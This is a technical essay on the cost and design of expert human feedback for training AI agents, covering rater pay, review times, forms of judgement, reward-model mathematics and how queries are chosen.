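The best-documented prices come from Mercor, which hires professionals to train and grade models for AI developers. Angelo (2026), in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills,’*, reported an average of $86 an hour from the company's website. The site has since listed an average contracted rate of $90 and, on another page, an average of more than $95, which is the basis for the rate assumed above. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article in Dagens PS, cited $111 from Mercor's page for experts and about $125 from its chief executive, Brendan Foody. All of these averages come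 from the company and may cover different groups of workers.

An average over every profession is a poor guide to what a physician's time costs. It includes generalists who earn barely the minimum wage as well as doctors and elite programmers who earn $250 to $300 an hour, according to El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei*. In its *Medical Expert* listing, Mercor offered physicians $130 to $150 an hour for a six-week project. In its *Disease-Area Clinician* listing, it offered $150 to $230 to people who could judge whether a drug trial's results would change prescribing. Mercor reports that it paid biotech scientists $110 to $125 in most contracts.

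Physicians themselves report somewhat higher pay. Mozibox's *AI Tutoring Compensation* has collected 23 of their reports, with a median of $170 an hour and a range from $100 to $420. The sample is small and self-selected. At the median rate, the 20,000 judgements in the example would cost about $567,000.

The rates that make headlines are higher still. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports rates of up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, $170 for a specialist in condensed matter physics, and up to $120 for a software engineer. Mint reports up to $250 for a dermatologist. These are the maximum rates recruiters offer for particular roles, so a budget based on them would be too high for most projects.

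Advertised rates also vary widely between platforms. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares job adverts from 7 November to 4 December 2026. In medicine and nursing, the median advertised rate ran from $37 an hour at one platform to $180 at another, and in law from $20 to $141. Some of the difference arises because platforms hire in different countries and at different levels of seniority, so a low rate may not buy the same expertise as a high one.

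Physicians can compare these offers with what they earn from patients. The American Medical Association's *Results from the 2024 Physician Practice Information Survey* puts the cost of the physician's own work at $240.54 per hour of patient care in cardiology and $180.12 in obstetrics and gynaecology. A cardiologist would therefore need a non-financial reason to give up clinic hours for $150 an hour, but might accept that rate for work at home on a free evening.

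The developer pays more than the expert receives because the recruiter takes a share. Dagens PS reports that Mercor, a recruiter, pays out over $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year, and that its gross revenue passed an annual rate of $2 billion in June. Sacra, an investment research firm, explains that gross revenue is everything customers spend, including the experts' pay. Experts therefore receive roughly 73% of the customer's money, so an expert who earns $95 costs the developer about $130. The share is approximate because the figures may not come from the same month.

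### Why long tasks make judgements expensive

Ten minutes is a low estimate for judging professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measured how long experts take to judge work in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Each expert saw a request and its reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of finished work and justified the ranking in detail. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Grading a task for the first time took an expert 109 minutes, while doing the task took a professional 404 minutes.

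The team priced those 109 minutes at $86, using median US wages, but noted that people this experienced probably cost more. At $95 an hour, the same review costs $173, and at a physician's rate of $170 an hour, it costs $309. At 109 minutes each, the 700 comparisons in the first example would take 1,272 hours instead of 47 minutes.

GDPval also shows how quickly careful measurement uses up expert time. The team took three samples from each model for each of 220 tasks, and three experts graded every sample, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Even if each comparison took only one hour, at $95 an hour, evaluating one model once would cost about $188,000, not including any training.

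As agents take on longer tasks, experts need more time to judge the work because they have more to read and more material to check it against. One GDPval task came with 38 reference files. Errors in long work are also harder to find. An expert may have to repeat a calculation to notice a wrong figure on the second page of a financial model, and every later page may depend on that figure.

On average, the first review took 27% as long as the task. Reviewing was therefore faster than doing the task, as the case for ratings assumes, but only by a factor of about four. If the same proportion held for a task that takes a professional 40 hours, one review would take about 11 hours and cost about $1,000. The 27% is an average over tasks of very different lengths, so it may not hold for the longest ones. If the expert only chooses between two pieces of work after all that reading, the choice gives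 the reward model no more information than a 4-second choice between two clips. It makes sense to ask an expert who has just spent two hours on a document several questions about it, since the extra answers take little time.

### Scarcity, fatigue and delay

A project with a larger budget still draws on the same limited pool of specialists. Foody told Fast Company that demand from AI developers was three to four times what Mercor could supply, according to Dagens PS. Many of those who sign up have other jobs. El Cronista describes a hospital doctor who works 50 to 60 hours a week and spends about 10 more on Mercor projects. If each expert worked 10 hours a week, the 20,000 judgements in the example would take 20 people about 17 weeks, and 200,000 would take 100 people 33 weeks.

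OpenAI's collection of physicians' feedback shows that a large company can reach such numbers. OpenAI collected 600,000 items from 260 physicians. It does not give the time per item, but at 10 minutes each, they would take 100,000 hours, or a little under four hours a week per physician for two years.

Selecting and calibrating experts also takes time. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues required at least four years of professional experience, a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. A physician role described in Yulys' *Medical Expert Job in Remote* includes weekly calibration sessions, in which experts learn to apply the same standard. If 20 experts each spend an hour a week on calibration for 17 weeks, the sessions add about $32,000 at $95 an hour.

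Tired people judge less carefully, and a project's pay terms can make this worse. The evidence from this market is anecdotal. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a contractor whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. Another contractor, in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), had just lost a project without warning when Mercor offered her a new one on a Sunday evening, grading chatbot conversations. She worked until she had to sleep. Both had good reason to hurry, and the developer who received their judgements could not easily have told the rushed ones from the rest.

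Delay matters because training needs on-policy feedback. Suppose a team trains in ten rounds and needs 2,000 new judgements for each. At 10 minutes per judgement, 20 experts who each give 10 hours a week need about 12 days per round. The team can stop training while it waits, but this leaves the hardware idle unless there is other work for it. On a cluster that costs $1,000 an hour, each idle wait costs about $280,000, nearly as much as the judgements for all ten rounds. The team can also keep training, as the 2017 system did, but then the judgements describe an older policy by the time they arrive. Hiring more experts shortens each round but raises the cost of recruiting and training them.

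Then there is disagreement. GDPval's experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. To see what extra raters can do about it, suppose that every comparison has one right answer and that each expert independently finds it with probability $p$. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.71, \quad \text{which gives } p \approx 0.82.$$

A majority vote of three such experts would be right about 92% of the time, but would take three times as much expert time. Real experts may also disagree because they have different preferences. One lawyer may want a contract that protects the client against every risk, while another wants one that both sides will sign. A third lawyer can break the tie, but the disagreement remains, and someone has to decide which kind of contract the model should write.

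### A pilot before the budget

A team can measure most of these quantities in a cheap pilot before it commits to the full project. Mercor's drug project recruited clinicians for a paid pilot, with the possibility of more work if the project grew. In the example of 20,000 judgements, ten experts could judge 100 items between them, with two experts per item and the pairs varied across items. These 200 judgements would take about 33 hours and cost about $3,200, or 1% of the planned spending.

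The experts being timed should come from the same source as those who will do the main work, with the same pay and training. The items they rate should come from the current model and include some longer ones, since the model will probably attempt longer tasks as it improves. Timing experts on one-page answers will be of little use if the team knows that its next model will write ten-page reports.

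The software should record how long experts spend on each part of the work. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value that AI systems produce per unit of energy, separates the time experts spent reading the request, using source files, doing the task and checking the result. For experts who worked with an AI system, the study also separates active time from time spent waiting for the system. A judging pilot can use similar categories, with replay and writing the justification in place of doing the task.

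The team should base its budget on the mean time per judgement rather than the median, because a few very long reviews can account for much of the total. The two can differ widely. For example, tasks in GDPval's open set have a mean estimated value (time multiplied by wages) of $398 and a median of $175. The team should also analyse each expert's first few items separately, since Patwardhan and colleagues note that review gets faster as people become familiar with a task.

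To look for fatigue, the program can show the items in random order and compare judgements made early and late in a session. A week later, it can show each expert two or three of the same items again. If experts contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, the question is probably unclear or the differences between items are too small to see. If they give the same answers again but disagree with each other, they are applying different standards.

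A pilot of this size gives only rough estimates. With 100 double-rated items and 71% agreement, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from 62% to 80%. If the standard deviation of the judgement times equals their mean, 200 judgements give the mean to within about 14%. The real uncertainty is larger, because judgements by the same expert resemble each other. The pilot also provides little information about $N$, which the team must estimate from a rehearsal or from early training rounds.

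If the pilot gives a mean of 14 minutes where the plan assumed 10, the 20,000 judgements would cost $443,000 instead of $317,000, and the original budget would pay for only about 14,300. Before accepting the higher cost or the smaller number, the team should check the time records. If the experts spent 4 of the 14 minutes finding and opening files, a better display would bring the mean back to 10 minutes without the experts having to read faster. If they spent the whole time checking the work, the team needs a larger budget, fewer judgements or a different question.

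## Choosing what to ask the expert and how to interpret the answer

The form of a question affects both how long the expert needs and how much the agent can learn from the answer. Suppose a robot carries a full cup of tea to a table and spills some on the way. A person watching could respond in at least six ways:

| Form of judgement | Example | What it conveys |
|---|---|---|
| Score | "6 out of 10" | How good the attempt was on a scale |
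| Pairwise comparison | "Better than the last attempt" | Which of two attempts was better |
| Success label | "Failed" | Whether the attempt met a standard |
| Directional correction | "Slower" | Which way to change the action, but not how far |
| Intervention | Takes hold of the arm before the cup tips | That the robot was heading for trouble, and what to do about it |
| Judgement with a reason | "The last one was better, because this one spilled" | Which attempt was better and what decided it |

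A program then has to turn the answer into a training signal, which requires an assumption about what the expert meant. A wrong assumption can ruin the training even if every answer was sensible.

### Information per answer and per minute

Daniel and colleagues chose scores because a score can carry more information than a comparison. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so a comparison carries at most one bit. They cite a review by the psychologist George Miller, which concluded that people convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits when they judge stimuli that vary in one dimension, such as the pitch of a tone. That is enough to distinguish roughly 3 to 15 levels, so a scale from −1000 to 1000, like the one for the grasping robot, offers far more values than a teacher can use reliably.

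The usual reply is that people compare more consistently than they score. Daniel and colleagues themselves accept that people are better at relative judgements and that their ratings of actions are noisy. A teacher may give a grasp 6 in the morning and 8 in the afternoon, and a colleague may never give more than 7. Neither problem affects a side-by-side comparison of two grasps. Miller's figures allow for confusion between neighbouring levels, but they come from laboratory tests with simple stimuli and do not cover a physician whose standards drift over several weeks of rating.

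Mistakes also reduce the information in a comparison. If the teacher picks the wrong option at random with probability $p$, each comparison carries at most

$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. With 5% of answers flipped, this is about 0.71 bits, and with 10% it is 0.53. GDPval's experts were right about 82% of the time under the simple model of disagreement in the previous section, which leaves only 0.32 bits for a comparison that takes over an hour.

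How much information a teacher gives per minute depends on how long they have to watch or read. At the 2017 raters' pace of about 4 seconds per pair of clips, a teacher makes 15 comparisons a minute, which carry up to 10.7 bits if 5% are wrong. To match this rate, a score worth 1.6 bits would have to take less than 9 seconds, and one worth 3.9 bits less than 22 seconds. With such short clips, either comparisons or scores could give more information per minute.

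Now suppose that a physician needs 10 minutes to read and check each response, and that the judgement itself takes no time. In an hour, she could do any of the following:

- Score six responses, for 10 to 23 bits.
- Compare three new pairs, for about 2.1 bits.
- Compare six new responses with one she already knows, as in *APRIL*, for about 4.3 bits.
- Rank six responses to the same question, for up to 9.5 bits, since there are 720 possible orders.

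The figure for ranking assumes the expert makes no mistakes, so it is somewhat optimistic. But comparing pairs of new responses is still clearly a poor use of her time when she spends most of it reading.

All these figures are upper limits, and an answer carries less information if the program could have predicted it. Success labels are easy to give, but this problem affects them most because almost every attempt fails early in training. If 2% of attempts succeed, a label carries 0.14 bits on average. A failure label also doesn't distinguish a robot that spilled a few drops from one that threw the cup across the room.

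### A study that counted minutes

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, timed several kinds of question and plotted the results against minutes of feedback. The agent drove a simulated racing car. The team first trained a world model (a simulator learned from recordings) on 600 earlier drives. A person then took five minutes to drive ten laps inside it, making some mistakes on purpose. The questions used clips from these laps. The agent later chose its actions by planning ahead with the world model and the learned reward.

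| Question | Seconds per answer | Answers used for the best model | Minutes of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this moment good, neutral or unsafe? | 1.66 | 2,205 | 61 |
| Which of these two clips is better? | 7.09 | 500 | 59 |
| Which is better, or are they equal? | 7.36 | 500 | 62 |
| Is each clip safe, and if both are, which is better? | 7.88 | 500 | 66 |

From 20 minutes of feedback onwards, all the comparison methods produced considerably better driving than the labels for the same amount of the person's time, even though labels can carry more information per minute. A person can give 36 three-way labels a minute, which carry up to 57 bits in total, but only 8 or 9 comparisons, which carry at most one bit each.

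Two features of the labels probably explain why they did worse. The person labelled 49 successive moments in each clip, and a car that is on the grass at one moment is usually still there at the next, so most labels repeated the one before. The label "good" meant that the car had reached a new patch of road, but the patches were hard to see in the simulator's blurry pictures, so the person often had to infer the label from how hard the car was accelerating. A count of bits therefore gives an upper limit on what a teacher could convey, but a trial is needed to find out how much of it helps the agent.

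The safety question is a very simple way to ask the person for a reason. If only one clip is safe, the program automatically marks it as preferred, and the person compares the two only if both are safe. This added less than a second per answer. With 300 or more answers, the car trained this way left the road much less than the cars trained on plain comparisons. But it also slowed down more in the bends and covered less of the track. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest plain comparisons for a race and the safety question for a city centre.

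The team then corrupted some of the answers. Flipping 60% of the answers about pairs in which both cars stayed on the road did little harm to the model trained with the safety question but badly damaged the others. Errors about safety were far more harmful. The model was somewhat resistant when up to 10% of those answers were wrong, but failed once the share passed 15%. A second person who answered the same questions disagreed with the first on 2% of the safety-critical pairs and 23% of the rest, excluding pairs that either of them skipped. The model trained on the second person's answers drove about as well. These results come from a single game, with ten test drives per model, and one person gave most of the answers.

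Experts can also give reasons in ordinary language. *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* summarises work in which Bıyık's group taught robots people's preferences through remarks such as a request to cut a dessert into larger pieces. This was almost twice as fast as comparisons in elapsed time, because the person had to watch only one attempt. What a person chooses to mention is also informative, since someone who complains about the size of the slices but not the syrup is probably content with the syrup. Spoken reasons are harder to interpret than button presses, though, because "too fast" could refer to the whole movement or only to its last second.

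### Corrections and interventions

A directional correction shows the agent how to improve, which a low score does not. In *CueLearner*, Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) tested such corrections on a simulated billiards table and on a four-legged robot that had to walk to a goal without hitting anything. The teacher marked each action as right or as needing to turn clockwise or anticlockwise. A neural network learned to predict these corrections, so a few hundred of them could guide the agent in situations the teacher had never seen. During practice, the program adjusted the agent's proposed actions in small steps in the predicted direction.

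With 500 to 1,000 corrections, the billiards agent needed about a third fewer training steps than it did without help. Getting the same benefit from yes-or-no labels, which marked whether a shot was close to the right direction, took five times as many answers. On the walking task, 350 to 500 corrections were enough, while yes-or-no labels took almost ten times as many. That task needed even fewer demonstrations, only 50 to 100. The teachers in these comparisons were programs that knew good solutions.

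Part of the advantage arises because yes-or-no labels are more predictable. In the walking task, the label was "yes" if the direction was within 20° of the right one. A random direction is that close only 11% of the time, so the label carries about half a bit of information. "Clockwise or anticlockwise" carries nearly a full bit because the two answers are about equally likely. In billiards the margin was 5°, so the label carries less than 0.2 bits. The rest of the advantage presumably arises because the agent has to find a better direction by itself after a "no".

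In a separate test, members of the team gave 500 corrections by hand in under 40 minutes, or less than 5 seconds each. A robot trained on them in simulation walked through real obstacle courses with only minor scrapes.

Corrections worked badly when the policy needed large changes. When the team rotated the robot's distance sensor by 15°, its success rate fell from 93% to 72%, and 500 corrections raised it to 82%. In a building very different from the training environments, the robot succeeded 68% of the time without corrections. Small corrections did not help, and when the team allowed changes of up to 180°, success fell to 61% and collisions rose from 4% to 21%. A route-planning program allowed the same changes to the robot's actions succeeded 93% of the time, so better routes existed, but the network had not learned them from the corrections. Corrections also require an action with an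 obvious direction. An expert can tell a walking robot to move more to the left, but changes to a contract don't lie along a single scale that a lawyer could use to correct the model.

In an intervention, the teacher takes control when necessary and gives it back afterwards. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, trained a small model car this way. Their method learns from three parts of each drive:

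- Up to shortly before the takeover, it assumes that the driving was good enough, because the teacher let it continue.
- It treats the last 15 steps before the takeover, about 3 metres, as bad.
- During the takeover, it learns to do what the teacher did.

With Spencer and colleagues' method, the car learned to avoid collisions on a sharp right turn after 311 steps of human control, or roughly a minute. A simpler method that learned only from the takeovers needed 223, but its car weaved because most of the training data showed someone rescuing it. Spencer and colleagues' method also learned from the stretches when the teacher didn't take over, which made the steering about 40% less jerky. The teacher still has to watch during those stretches, though, and counting every step of driving, their method used 1,120 steps and the simpler one 560. The smoother car therefore took about twice as much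 of the teacher's attention.

When the expert intervenes also matters. In a driving simulation, a teacher who intervened too readily spent a lot of effort and kept the car from meeting situations it needed to learn about, while one who rarely intervened taught it almost nothing. In another driving game, a program that judged similar scenes inconsistently limited how good the learner could become, no matter how many examples the learner received.

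If a teacher doesn't step in, this may mean that the agent is doing well, or only that stepping in is too much trouble. Bıyık describes a model that includes this cost. In simplified form, the probability that a person intervenes is

$$P(\text{intervene}) = \Phi\big(Q(s, a_{\text{teacher}}) - Q(s, a_{\text{agent}}) - c\big)$$

where $Q$ is the long-run value of an action, $a_{\text{teacher}}$ is what the person thinks the agent should do, $a_{\text{agent}}$ is what they expect it to do, $c$ is the effort of intervening, and $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If the teacher's action is better by 2 and the effort is 1, the teacher steps in 84% of the time. If fatigue raises the effort to 3, they step in only 16% of the time. A program that still assumes an effort of 1 would interpret the tired teacher's inaction as approval.

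### Turning comparisons into a reward

The Bradley–Terry model, which DPO also uses, follows from a simple assumption about how teachers choose. Suppose two clips, A and B, have summed rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$. The teacher does not perceive these exactly, so each clip seems to have a quality equal to its reward plus some random error, and the teacher picks the one that seems better. Suppose also that the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of an error below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. With $d = R_A - R_B$, the probability that A seems better is

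$$P(A \succ B) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-x}\exp(-e^{-x})\,\exp(-e^{-(x+d)})\,dx$$

The first two factors give the density of A's error at $x$, and the third gives the chance that B's error is small enough for A to stay ahead. Substituting $t = e^{-x}$ makes the integral easy to solve:

$$P(A \succ B) = \int_0^{\infty} e^{-t(1+e^{-d})}\,dt = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}} = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}}$$

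If the errors follow the normal distribution instead, the same reasoning gives Thurstone's model, which Bıyık lists as the other common choice.

With summed rewards of 2 and 1, the model predicts that the teacher prefers A with probability $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. The reward model learns by adjusting its rewards to make the teacher's actual answers as probable as possible. It does this by minimising

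$$L = -y\ln P(A \succ B) - (1-y)\ln\big(1-P(A \succ B)\big)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the teacher chose A, 0 if they chose B, and 0.5 if they called the clips equal. If the teacher chose A, the loss is 0.31. If they chose B, it is 1.31, and training moves the two rewards closer together or reverses their order.

The model already expects mistakes between clips of similar quality, but it treats a mistake between very different clips as almost impossible. Real teachers occasionally press the wrong button or look away. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed in 2017 that the teacher answers at random 10% of the time. Half of those answers are right by luck, so even an obvious comparison goes wrong 5% of the time. In the example, the probability becomes

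$$0.9 \times 0.73 + 0.1 \times 0.5 \approx 0.71$$

Allowing for random answers barely changes the loss on close calls, but it greatly reduces the loss from careless mistakes. If the reward model scores A 10 higher than B and the teacher chooses B, the loss is about 10 without the allowance and about 3 with it, so one careless answer has much less influence on the reward model. The allowance covers only random errors. If a certain kind of behaviour regularly misleads teachers, the reward model will still learn to reward it.

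The same loss shows how the safety question affected the racing car. Kazantzidis and colleagues set $y$ to 1 when only clip A was safe, but to 0.75 when both were safe and the person preferred A. With $y = 0.75$, the loss is lowest when the reward difference is $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. With $y = 1$, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so safety counts for more than speed.

Comparisons give the program no information about absolute quality. Adding 5 to the reward of every clip leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If a physician compares two answers that both recommend a dangerous dose, the program learns from her choice which one is less bad, but not that both should be kept from patients.

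### Turning scores into a reward

Scores do have an absolute level, and the problem is to separate the expert's opinion from the noise in it. Daniel and colleagues used Gaussian process regression. They described each grasp by its outcome $o$, a short list of measurements such as fingertip forces, and assumed that the expert's rating equals an unknown function of the outcome plus random noise:

$$R = f(o) + \eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_n^2)$$

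Here the Gaussian process assumes that similar outcomes, rather than similar policy settings, deserve similar ratings. It measures similarity with a function such as

$$k(o, o') = v\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|o-o'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where $v$ describes how widely ratings vary and $\ell$ is the distance over which outcomes stop resembling each other. Let $\mathbf{r}$ list the ratings so far, $\mathbf{k}$ the similarities between a new outcome $o_*$ and each rated one, and $K$ the similarities among the rated outcomes, with $\sigma_n^2$ added along the diagonal for the noise. The prediction for the new outcome is then

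$$\text{mean} = \mathbf{k}^{\top}K^{-1}\mathbf{r}, \qquad \text{variance} = v - \mathbf{k}^{\top}K^{-1}\mathbf{k}$$

For example, suppose the expert has given one grasp a rating of 8, where 0 is average, with $v = 25$ and $\sigma_n^2 = 4$. The process doesn't take the 8 at face value:

| Outcome to predict | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| The same outcome | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| One distance $\ell$ away | 4.2 | 4.1 |
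| Three distances away | 0.1 | 5.0 |

If the expert later contradicts the earlier rating by giving the same outcome a 4, its mean drops to 5.6. Its standard deviation still shrinks to 1.4, because the estimate now rests on more evidence. The policy search uses the mean as its reward, and the program can use the variance to decide when to ask for another rating.

The noise term assumes that errors are independent and average to zero. An expert who grows stricter over a month breaks this assumption, because all the later ratings are too low. The method also depends on a good description of outcomes. Fingertip forces describe a grasp well, but no equally short list of measurements works for a medical answer.

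*Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by converting scores into comparisons. If one attempt scored 7 and another 4, the program records that the teacher preferred the first. A neural network then learns from these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. Because every attempt can be paired with every other, 300 scores yield 44,850 pairs, but these are far from independent, since one misjudged score affects 299 of them. The team therefore softened the labels so that a small difference in scores counts as weaker evidence than a large one. The correction is fairly mild, because with their settings a half-point difference gives a label of 0.92 and a five-point difference gives 0.99.

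On four simulated robot tasks, with a program giving the answers, this method did as well as or better than PEBBLE, an established method based on comparisons, even though PEBBLE received more than three times as many answers. Much of this advantage disappears if one counts viewing time. A score required watching an episode of up to 300 steps, and a comparison required two clips of 50 steps, so a person would have had to watch about the same amount for either method. In a small trial by Liu and colleagues, human users trained a robot arm to press a button with about 300 scores. To help them stay consistent, the screen showed four earlier attempts with their scores, which the users could revise.

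### Four meanings of "good"

The models so far apply to judgments of a whole clip or outcome. When a teacher watches an agent live and says "good" after a single move, the program also has to determine what the word refers to. For example, suppose an agent starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid, and the goal is in the top right. The teacher says "good" whenever the agent moves right or up, which brings it closer to the goal, and says nothing when it moves left or down. The run ends when the agent reaches the goal.

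*Reward shaping* treats each "good" as a reward for the state the agent has just reached, and the agent tries to maximize the total. The direct route earns four points in four moves. The agent can also go right, up, left and down, back to the start, earning two points per lap. After three laps it has six points and can keep going. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, but this doesn't solve the problem. If each reward counts for 10% less than the one a step before, the direct route is worth 3.4 points and endless circling is worth 5.5. So even though every "good" was accurate, the agent keeps circling and never reaches the goal.

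The teacher could prevent this by taking a point away for every move left or down, so that each lap adds up to zero. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues) points out that in general the total must not depend on the path taken, and that a person would have to keep track of an enormous amount of information to ensure this. It also cites research showing that people give more praise than criticism, and this imbalance is what lets a loop produce a net gain of points.

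*TAMER*, a method by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, trains a model to predict the teacher's immediate response to each action. It then picks the action with the best predicted response, without adding up later praise. This works if the teacher has already taken the action's consequences into account, so Liu and colleagues describe TAMER as treating feedback as the long-run value of an action. On the grid, the model predicts praise for right and up and silence for left and down, so the agent walks straight to the goal. But people tend to stop praising an agent once it seems to have learned the task, as research cited by Cederborg and colleagues also found. If the program records their silence as zero, the predicted response to correct moves falls towards that for wrong ones.

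*COACH*, which James MacGlashan and colleagues published in 2017, treats "good" as meaning "better than what you usually do". The feedback replaces $R(\tau) - b(s)$ in the policy gradient, so praise makes an action more likely and silence leaves the policy unchanged. A teacher who stops praising a learned move does no harm, because that move is now what the agent usually does. COACH can go wrong when the teacher grades against a fixed standard. If an agent that normally takes the direct route takes a harmless detour and the teacher says "good", the detour becomes more likely.

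*Policy shaping* takes "good" as evidence that the action was right. The probability of this is

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta}+(1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the number of times the teacher has approved of the action in that state minus the number of times they have disapproved, and $C$ is the probability that any one judgement is correct. With $C = 0.7$, one "good" gives 0.70, two give 0.84 and three give 0.93. The agent multiplies this by its own estimate of how promising the action is, based on experience. More praise makes it more confident about an action but is not a prize to collect, so it has no reason to circle.

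The teacher's silence still affects the agent's choices, however. In the grid, an action that never gets a response keeps a probability of 0.5. If the agent has no experience of its own and must choose between a move with three approvals and a move that met with silence, it picks the approved one only 65% of the time. If the teacher had instead called the second move bad three times, the agent would pick the approved one 93% of the time. The formula also assumes that the teacher's mistakes are independent, so a teacher who wrongly approves of the same move five times raises its probability to 0.99.

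Cederborg and colleagues tested policy shaping with 26 volunteers, who judged recorded moves in Pac-Man. The agents also learned from the game's score, so the feedback only had to speed up their learning. On one board, agents with human feedback averaged 462 points over 1,000 games of training, compared with 426 for agents without a teacher and 444 for those taught by a program that knew a way to win. On the other board, the averages were 413, 354 and 372, in the same order. The program criticised any move that differed from its own strategy, while people may have accepted several good ones.

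The volunteers gave no response to about 30% of the moves. The researchers told one group that silence would count as approval, and agents trained on that group's answers scored 447 and 371. They told a second group that silence would mean Pac-Man could have done better, and agents trained on its answers scored 459 and 410. A developer should therefore tell teachers how the program will interpret silence and test whether that instruction improves the data.

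### Which question to ask

The choice depends mainly on what takes up the expert's time and on how far the agent still has to go:

- For short clips that anyone can judge, ask for comparisons and let raters answer "equal" or skip a pair. Forced answers about clips that look the same add noise.
- For long work that takes minutes or hours to check, ask for a score or a ranking of several pieces. A written list of criteria (a rubric) can make the answers more consistent.
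- If some behaviour is unacceptable, ask about that separately, before asking which attempt is better. A comparison can't reveal that both attempts are unsafe, so check some of these answers twice.
- If the agent is nearly right and its actions have an obvious direction, ask for corrections. For an agent that needs to change its whole approach, demonstrations are more likely to help.
- If someone has to supervise the agent anyway, record the interventions. The record should also show when the supervisor was watching, because inaction means nothing if they had left the room.
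- Use success labels when successes and failures are both common.

When two forms of feedback both seem suitable, the team can test both in its pilot. It should give each the same amount of expert time, including time spent watching and reading, and then compare the resulting policies. For the racing car, a comparison took more than four times as long as a label, but the agent still learned more per minute of expert time from comparisons.

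## Choosing which behaviours the expert sees, and when

An agent in training produces far more behaviour than an expert can judge, so a program has to decide which examples to show. The useful examples are those where the expert's answer could change what the agent does. Suppose a team must choose between policy A, which is worth 6 on the expert's scale, and policy B, which is equally likely to be worth 8 or 2. Without asking, the team chooses A, because B averages only 5. If the expert can reveal B's true worth, the team chooses B when it is worth 8 and A when B is worth 2, for an average of 7, so asking gains 1 point on average. If B were instead worth either 5.5 or 4.5, the team would still be unsure about B, but asking would gain nothing because the team would choose A whatever the expert said.

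Decision theorists call this quantity the expected value of information, and Christiano and colleagues (2017) called it the ideal basis for choosing queries. It is rarely practical to calculate, because the program would have to work out the best policy for every possible answer to every possible query. A 2015 method by Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues did something similar by looking for the rating that would change the policy most. But Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, found that this took too much computation when there were many candidate queries. Most systems therefore use a simpler rule.

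### Four rules for choosing a query

For each behaviour, the simpler rules need only the reward model's predicted rating, $\mu$, and the standard deviation of that prediction, $\sigma$. A Gaussian process supplies both. Some rules also use $f^*$, the rating of the best behaviour so far.

- *Uncertainty sampling* picks the behaviour with the largest $\sigma$.
- *Probability of improvement* picks the one most likely to beat the best so far, which is the one with the largest $\Phi(z)$, where $z = (\mu - f^*)/\sigma$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.
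- *Expected improvement* also counts the size of the gain. It picks the largest $(\mu - f^*)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\varphi(z)$, where $\varphi$ is the normal density.
- *Upper confidence bound* picks the largest $\mu + \kappa\sigma$, which is an optimistic estimate of the rating. The number $\kappa$ sets the degree of optimism.

For example, suppose the best grasp so far has a rating of 7 and the program can ask about three others:

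| Grasp | Predicted rating | Uncertainty | Probability of improvement | Expected improvement | Upper bound ($\kappa = 2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.2 | 0.5 | 66% | 0.32 | 8.2 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 37% | 0.76 | 12 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 12% | 0.28 | 11 |

Uncertainty sampling selects C, which is probably a bad grasp. Probability of improvement selects A, which is nearly certain to be about as good as the best grasp already known. Expected improvement and the upper bound both select B, but the upper bound switches to C if $\kappa$ is above 2.5.

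Daniel and colleagues compared all of these rules except pure uncertainty sampling on a simulated five-link arm that had to reach a point. The rules produced similar final policies but made very different numbers of queries. Upper confidence bound made the most, partly because the recommended value of $\kappa$ is large and grows with the number of ratings. For ten ratings of outcomes with five measurements each, and a 10% chance that the bound fails, $\kappa$ is about 5.3. Probability of improvement made the fewest queries and ended with slightly worse policies. The team chose it for the real robot because the expert's time mattered most there.

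### Why an uncertain case may be useless to ask about

Sometimes the reward model is unsure because the expert is. Suppose four reward models, trained on the same judgements from different starting points, each predict the probability that the expert will prefer the first of two answers:

| Pair | Four predictions | Average | Variance | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 bits |
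| Y | 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.40 bits |

The average prediction makes both pairs look like a toss-up. For pair X, all the models agree that the two answers are equally good, so the expert's choice will be a coin flip that teaches the program nothing. For pair Y, the models hold opposite views, and the expert's choice will show which of them are closer to the truth. The last column measures this difference as

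$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

where $p_m$ is the prediction of model $m$, $\bar p$ is the average over all $M$ models, and $H$ is the information in a yes-or-no answer with that probability. The second term subtracts the unpredictability that would remain even if the program knew which model was right.

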